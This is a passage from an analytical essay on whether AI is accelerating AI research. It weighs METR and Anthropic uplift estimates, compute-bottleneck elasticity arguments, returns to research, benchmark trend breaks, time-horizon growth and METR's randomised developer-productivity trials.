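The calculation holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and Kwa gives three reasons why it might not be. One is that code written with AI may be wordier. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which is Kwa's admittedly shaky central estimate, real output has risen 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the researcher uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the baseline between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, and he didn't find the newer models much wordier.

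Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. The formulas account for some of this by valuing each extra piece of code less than the last, but they may not account for enough. Finally, Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but they may write more code simply because doing it with AI is fun.

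Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the researcher uplift below 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gave them more weight. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. By the same formulas, that would mean a researcher uplift of 1.6 and a speedup of about 1.3, compared with a speedup of about 1.7 under Kwa's central estimate. The figures could also be too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's original uplift of 2.83 rises to 3.22.

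Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement by sampling its code and recording how its researchers spend their time. Outsiders cannot tell from the statistic alone whether the speedup is hard to notice or close to a doubling.

### From a doubling back to the researchers

METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from this estimate to ask how much faster the company's researchers must be working to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

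Like Greenblatt, Cotra accounts for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs. If those runs don't grow any faster, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If researchers and computing power matter about equally in finding better algorithms, researcher uplift has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, it would have to be about 10.

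An uplift of 10 is more than a company would get from hiring ten times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved such an uplift by hiring any number of people.

Greenblatt's rule gives similar results. The table shows the researcher uplift needed for each overall speedup. The figures include his deduction for training runs but not the extra uplift needed as ideas get harder to find.

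| Overall speedup | Researcher uplift needed | If the labour exponent is between 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.7 to 21 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 to 102 |

An earlier estimate fits this pattern. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that tripling the pace of software progress would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

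Arguing in this direction magnifies errors. If AI's true speedup at Anthropic was 1.5 rather than 2, the table's central estimate falls from 5.3 to 2.8. The choice of exponent matters even more. With a labour exponent of 0.3, researchers would need to be about 21 times as fast to double overall progress, which is still only about half of the 40 implied by Anthropic's own estimate. According to Greenblatt, a model from the AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI progress, implies about 8.

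The estimate of 10 also isn't new evidence that progress has doubled, because Cotra derived it from the doubling. It gets partial support from Anthropic's staff, who informally estimate their own uplift from internal models at about 12. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and Cotra describes the figure of 10 as very uncertain.

### How tight is the limit from computing power?

Greenblatt and Cotra both treat computing power as a moderate bottleneck. If it were a strict complement to labour, adding more or better researchers would eventually achieve almost nothing without more chips. Most of the debate about this bottleneck concerns a software intelligence explosion, one that happens on a fixed stock of hardware.

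Epoch AI has argued that a software intelligence explosion could end early. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research were similar, Epoch wrote, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If labour and computing power have equal weight, progress could never exceed about 6 times today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers were added or how capable they were. Other elasticity estimates from across the economy give ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

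The assumption of equal weight matters nearly as much as the elasticity. At Epoch's elasticity, a weight of 0.3 on computing power raises the ceiling to about 20, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4. Nobody knows the right weight for AI research, so the ceiling would be uncertain even if we knew the elasticity.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing. A sixfold ceiling on the speed-up would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve ten times faster. Forethought finds this implausible because they could do so much to design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of software. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.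 Those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but much of the change would come from smarter and faster ones. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion, though it could still stop the later ones. Allowing for this, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

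Greenblatt and Lifland make a simpler argument against a tight limit in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They describe an AI company with the usual computing power but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects it to make much less progress, they argue, should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument has some force, but the gain need not be as large as the loss. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth would slow progress to 18% of its former pace, while a tenfold increase would raise it only to 1.8 times that pace.

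A more concrete dispute is whether small experiments are good enough. As algorithms become more efficient, a company can run more experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought replies that these have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

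*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, provides evidence for the sceptic. Josephson's team reviewed past improvements to language models and tested several on a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They measured how much more computing the model would need to perform as well without each improvement. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Another, multi-query attention, gave no gain in training the small model but became important in large models because it saves memory. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the total historical gain came from advances that need a lot of computing power to show their value.

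If that is typical, AI researchers restricted to small experiments could miss the most valuable ideas or wrongly reject them. But nearly all of the large-scale advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% depends heavily on one invention. The team also tested only a small model and left out improvements made after initial training. Josephson answers Forethought's historical point by saying that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Josephson thereby concedes that experiments near the size of the largest runs aren't always necessary. But the answer also suggests that useful experiments have been getting larger, which would be a problem if the supply of chips stopped growing.

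In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

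The authors then measured the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. Because those runs kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, so more of one would not help without more of the other.

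An intelligence explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion would require algorithms that could improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The higher one fell to 0.89 when the price of computing was calculated another way, though the margin of error includes values on both sides of 1. The lower estimate has a more basic problem. For lack of data on research computing, the paper assumes that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and the paper acknowledges that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's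 R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which both authors later co-wrote, describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. It adds that AI systems doing research also need computing power to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth continues, AI labour and experiments will increasingly compete for the same chips. Recent theory hasn't settled the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human research labour, but explicitly leaves out the conditions under which computing power would prevent an explosion.

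Several of these researchers share the view expressed in the title of another Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and see how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in the trial, or just asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

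A survey that asks managers about doubling labour might not reveal much about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling labour raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.46 if it is 2, and managers are unlikely to be able to distinguish between these. A tenfold increase would give factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart. AI makes a tenfold trial more practical, since a company can give one team ten times as much AI labour without hiring anyone.

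### What a small speedup can hide

Bottlenecks make small early signals weak evidence for two reasons. First, a coding uplift of 1.5 is about equally likely whether AI research is close to a ceiling or far from one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Second, the resulting speedup in overall progress, 1.07 to 1.11, would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model release and the next, so outsiders couldn't tell whether faster coding had sped up overall progress at all.

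A large overall speedup is more informative, because the tightest bottlenecks would make it impossible. Suppose that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, and that labour and computing power have equal weight. If the elasticity were below about 0.57, AI could never double the overall pace of progress by speeding up researchers. A doubling caused by AI would rule out some of the futures in which progress stalls early. It would not show that progress will keep accelerating, because the maximum pace could be only slightly higher than the doubled one.

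When overall progress has sped up enough for outsiders to notice, the speedup in researchers' work inside the company is already much larger. In the table based on Greenblatt's rule, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast when researchers are working 2.8 times as fast. If a government waits until the pace of progress has clearly doubled, AI may already be doing most of the research work. A modest overall speedup is therefore weak reassurance, especially if the company can remove the remaining bottleneck by automating another task or buying more chips.

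A company's trigger can also miss part of the acceleration, depending on how it is defined. Anthropic's threshold counts only the speedup due to AI and treats growth in computing power separately. Kwa describes a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By his formula, its research would then be moving about 5 times as fast as before, but the speedup due to AI would only just have reached twofold.

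## Plateaus: telling a one-time gain from compounding growth

AI progress can speed up in three ways that look the same at first. Capability can jump once and then grow at the old pace. The pace can rise to a higher level and stay there. Or the pace can keep rising, as in runaway acceleration. The first two are plateaus because the speedup does not compound.

Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises by 1 point a month, and a company releases a model every two months. Then one release gains 6 points instead of 2. If this was a one-time jump, the next release would gain 2 points again. If the pace has tripled for good, the next release would gain 6, and if the pace is still rising, it might gain 8. The first fast release is equally consistent with all three possibilities. The next release should show whether there was only a jump, but if gains normally vary by a point or two, a gain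 of 6 is hard to tell from a gain of 8, so it could take several more releases to find out whether the pace is still rising.

A plateau can still matter a great deal. In this example, the one-time jump leaves AI permanently four months ahead of schedule. If the pace triples and then stays constant, each year produces three years' worth of progress at the old pace, which could overwhelm a government's preparations even without compounding.

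### When a faster pace compounds

After full automation, whether a faster pace compounds depends on whether r is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues derive this condition from an equation that leaves out the limits that computing power and data impose.

Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work AI can do per unit of computing power. Its growth rate is its percentage rise per month.
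- c is a constant that sets the initial speed.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour helps. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that the same labour can achieve by 2^β.

On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

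The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of A | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| All five | 23 | 30 | 47 |

After one doubling, the three futures are indistinguishable. The second doubling takes about two months longer if r is 0.7 than if it is 1.2, and one delayed model release could explain that difference. After eighteen months, software would be about 12 times as good as at the start if r is 1.2, 8 times if it is 1 and 6 times if it is 0.7. A measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two would not reliably separate these. Yet if r is 1.2, the growth rate would already be 1.6 times its initial value, so progress would be accelerating while a government waited for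 clearer evidence.

Progress continues even when r is below 1. In the right-hand column, software still becomes 32 times better in about four years. When r is 1.2, the equation, taken literally, fits infinitely many doublings into the first 46 months. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, so runaway acceleration would also end in a plateau. The concern is how much AI would improve before reaching it.

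The equation also applies only to full automation, which no company has reached. Until then, people still supply some of the labour, so doubling A does not double total labour. But progress can still speed up because AI keeps taking over more tasks. That source of acceleration would end once every task was automated, and if r were below 1, progress would then slow down. Acceleration across several releases in a row is therefore not proof that progress will keep accelerating after full automation.

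### Estimates of r

Most published estimates of r are above 1, but not by enough to settle the question. Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that r was about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses that figure as its default. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the empirical evidence that feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, described the same kind of evidence as inconclusive.

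The more recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their widest 90% interval is 0.38 to 2.71. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the fifth doubling would take 33 months at the bottom of that interval and less than two days at the top.

Limited computing power would raise the value of r needed for compounding growth. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the condition in Whitfill and Wu amounts to requiring that r times labour's exponent exceed 1. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, r would have to exceed about 1.8.

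Even an exact value of r would not show how quickly progress accelerates, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the acceleration depends on their difference. With GATE's default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by only 6%. If the first doubling took six months, the growth rate would take more than four and a half years to double. If β were 1 and r were still 1.25, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 19%, and the growth rate would double in about a year and a half. GATE treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

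The data behind the estimates are poor as well. Researchers have measured research labour by counting the people who publish in a field. Chan and colleagues explain that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring areas whose work helped, and a broad one includes people whose work didn't. The estimates also use the efficiency of training AI systems, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running them. Economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion.

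A single r may also combine two effects of better software, which can make AI researchers cheaper to run or make each of them more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives each effect its own r and shows that, in its model, an explosion requires both to exceed 1. A high or low estimate of only one r is therefore incomplete evidence, although a reliable value below 1 for either would rule out an explosion in that model.

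### Reading a change of trend

Because r is so uncertain, many people look for acceleration directly in benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola (which reaches infinity on a finite date), on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted later ones.

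Progress on three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves with continually accelerating progress fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

The measures that sped up mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies may not have trained their models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which would make a change in trend hard to detect.

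The scales are another problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the ranking the same but makes progress appear to accelerate. To tell whether progress is steady or accelerating, researchers need a reason to think that equal steps on one of these scales represent equal gains in ability.

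The estimated speedup also depends on where the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic's capability index for April 2026 showed a speedup of 1.86 with a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with a break at Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain that size had previously taken about six months. This one gain largely determines the new slope if the break is at Opus 4.6, whereas a break at Opus 4.5 averages it with a slower period.

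The choice makes a large difference to a forecast. The same analysis applied both speedups to the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Horizons were doubling about every three months. The smaller speedup would cut the doubling time to 1.6 months, and the larger one would cut it to 0.7 months. After a year, horizons would be 16 times as long at the old pace, about 170 times as long with the smaller speedup, and more than 100,000 times as long with the larger one.

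The cause of the jump mattered too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount.
- AI was learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks faster and faster.
- AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own researchers enough to start a feedback loop.

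Todd found the first two most plausible, and neither would lead to compounding. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was much larger, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. Todd thought a feedback loop was less likely because the models available during development were weaker than Mythos Preview and had not made researchers productive enough to explain the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and also credited human research, but kept the details confidential.

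The explanation based on general skills is harder to dismiss. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little more to work for several months. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't develop like this, since a junior developer who can build a large feature alone can't necessarily plan and lead a project of a million lines of code.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is only weak evidence of a one-time jump, because Opus 4.7 probably belonged to a smaller class of model and came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development.

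By November a jump alone no longer fitted the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and showed that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the points quite well. The newer trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, close to the 28.8 that Anthropic got with the earlier break and far below 67.4. The moderate reading of the April data has therefore held up best so far. A government would have overreacted if it had treated the 4.28-fold figure as a trend, but would have missed a lasting increase in pace if it had dismissed the whole jump as a fluke.

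### Did time horizons slow down?

METR's time horizons provide a longer record. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the start of 2026, METR updated its tasks and estimates, which put the recent doubling time at roughly three and a half months.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, predicted that the faster trend would probably be temporary. Its argument was about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. A company that uses only 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can expand that tenfold while taking little compute from anything else. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it without buying more chips. The analysis therefore predicted that progress would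 slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, and return to a doubling every seven months.

On this account, the faster pace would be a plateau, but not a harmless one. Doubling every three and a half months for two years would make horizons about ten times as long as two years of growth at the old rate. If growth then returned to the old rate, AI would stay about two years ahead of the old trend.

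The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. METR's update that month added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. But that figure averages over almost three years, so a slowdown during 2026 would change it only gradually. The forecast also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, so it could still be right.

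The most recent horizons are too imprecise to exclude a modest slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR had seen no sign of slowing, but it also explained that an S-shaped curve would not help predict a slowdown, because before such a curve bends, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

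The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. However, the check could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect it.

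Measuring progress by time horizon can also distort a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, and a model's progress through the easier range would look very fast. This effect cannot explain the growth in 2026, because the best models already had a horizon of about five hours when the year began. Earlier progress may have been slower than it looked, in which case the real acceleration since then has been larger than it appears.

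A commenter on the forecast noticed that time horizons for 80% success had risen quickly while companies expanded reinforcement learning, then seemed to return to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3 model. These horizons remained above the old trend, so the fast rise looked like a one-time gain, even though horizons for 50% success showed no clear slowdown. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, and the commenter's pattern rested on only a few models.

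Results from companies' own work are less impressive than either trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. This suggests that progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on research, whereas a constant gap would mean only that real work lags behind benchmarks. The growth data cover only four months at one company, but internal tasks are closer than benchmarks to what matters for runaway acceleration.

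METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. AI could therefore keep improving exponentially at work that is easy to check while the rest of the research process limits overall progress.

### Plateaus that did not arrive

People have often wrongly predicted that AI progress was about to level off. Todd notes that the faster trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index began in early 2024, just as people were saying that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, was reaching its limits. Even forecasters who expected rapid progress have revised their forecasts upwards. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the previous record, Cotra considered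 that forecast much too conservative. Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade but now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

This record is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction that progress is about to stop, but it is weaker evidence that progress will compound. Such a prediction can be right about one method and wrong about AI as a whole, because companies may find a new method as the old one stops producing gains. Progress would then be a series of one-time gains that together look like a smooth trend. It could continue this way for years without AI speeding up AI research, and it would slow if the next method came late.

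Predictions of acceleration have failed too. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough to bring time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but several much larger training runs did not produce a very large jump.

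The most direct argument against a plateau relies on Cotra's point that researcher uplift has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace. If the pace doubled and stayed doubled for several years without faster growth in computing power or staff, that would be evidence that AI's contribution was still increasing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But the faster pace there had lasted only about a year. In the example where the first doubling takes six months, a year is barely enough for the second doubling if r is 1.2, and not quite enough if r is 0.7.

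## Uplift studies: what measured slowdowns and self-reports can show

Most uplift figures so far come from counts of code or from people's estimates of their own productivity. A randomised trial can check such estimates because it randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. The best-known trial, from early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. AI has improved too much since then for the slowdown to apply to current models, but the trial is still the best evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

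### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR, which ran the trial, paid them $150 an hour.

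The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose other tools or none. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by making code wordier or splitting the work into more pieces.

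In one trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the trial was fairly good evidence of a slowdown but poor evidence of its size.

Almost everyone had expected a speedup. The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, offering more pay for accurate answers. The economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning experts 38%. In terms of coding uplift, the developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5.

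The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were not bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The sample was too small to test each explanation properly.

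Several of these explanations would not apply to someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to such settings and expected that more reliable AI could speed up even the developers they studied.

### What the slowdown is evidence of

The slowdown is only weak evidence against runaway acceleration. Suppose a result like this had a 30% chance of occurring in early 2025 if runaway acceleration was coming and a 40% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 0.75, which would lower a 20% estimate of the probability of runaway acceleration to 16%. These numbers are invented, but very different ones would be hard to justify. Runaway acceleration could begin years after a model fails to help an expert with a million lines of familiar code. The developers also were not doing AI research or using a leading company's internal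 models.

The trial has stronger implications for self-reports. If people can feel 1.25 times as fast while working more slowly, a reported gain of that size does not establish that there is any gain. The median estimate of 4 from Anthropic's research staff is harder to dismiss, because an error of the same proportion would still leave an uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

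That correction is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the error in self-reports stays proportional as AI improves. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same productivity measure. The usual correction for self-reports is therefore based on data from 16 people using tools that are now nearly two years old.

### When developers won't work without AI

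METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

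Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they do not show that AI saved time. But METR concluded that the data were unreliable and that the real speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other people refused to take part for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI, though METR thought developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

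A small amount of withholding can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have tasks that would take 90 hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of those hours and 80% on the other 30, the tasks take 63 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.43. If the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured uplift is only 1.05.

Differences within the trial's data offer some evidence about the missing tasks, but it is unreliable. An outside re-analysis of the data that METR released put the speedup at 6% overall. It was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest, and the developer who gained most had a speedup of about 25%. The analyst reached a figure of roughly 20% by assuming that half of all the relevant work was missing and resembled the high end of the observed data. These assumptions were meant to be generous,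 and the analyst had picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. However, the withheld tasks could lie far outside the observed range, since finishing a 20-hour task in 2 hours, for example, would save 90% of the time.

Some developers had withheld tasks in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on those developers' work as a whole, even for early 2025.

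Time also became harder to measure because many developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so the hours they report for each task can overlap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models were causing "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial was "now unreliable".

The problem gets worse as AI gets better. If AI makes a developer ten times as fast, a task that takes 2 hours with AI takes 20 hours without it. At METR's original rate, the task would cost $3,000 instead of $300 without AI, and few people would agree to do it even for the money. The trial is increasingly left with the tasks where AI helps least. A government waiting for such a trial to measure a large uplift before it acts could therefore see little change for years while the real uplift grew.

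People's refusal to work without AI is also evidence, but it does not show how much faster they have become. Some developers in the first trial found that work took less effort with AI, and a person might insist on keeping a tool that saves effort but no time.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would prevent them from withholding individual tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimates less precise. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would solve the selection problem but make the work less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind that found a 56% speedup when developers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appeared many times in the AI's training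 data.

### Faster at which tasks?

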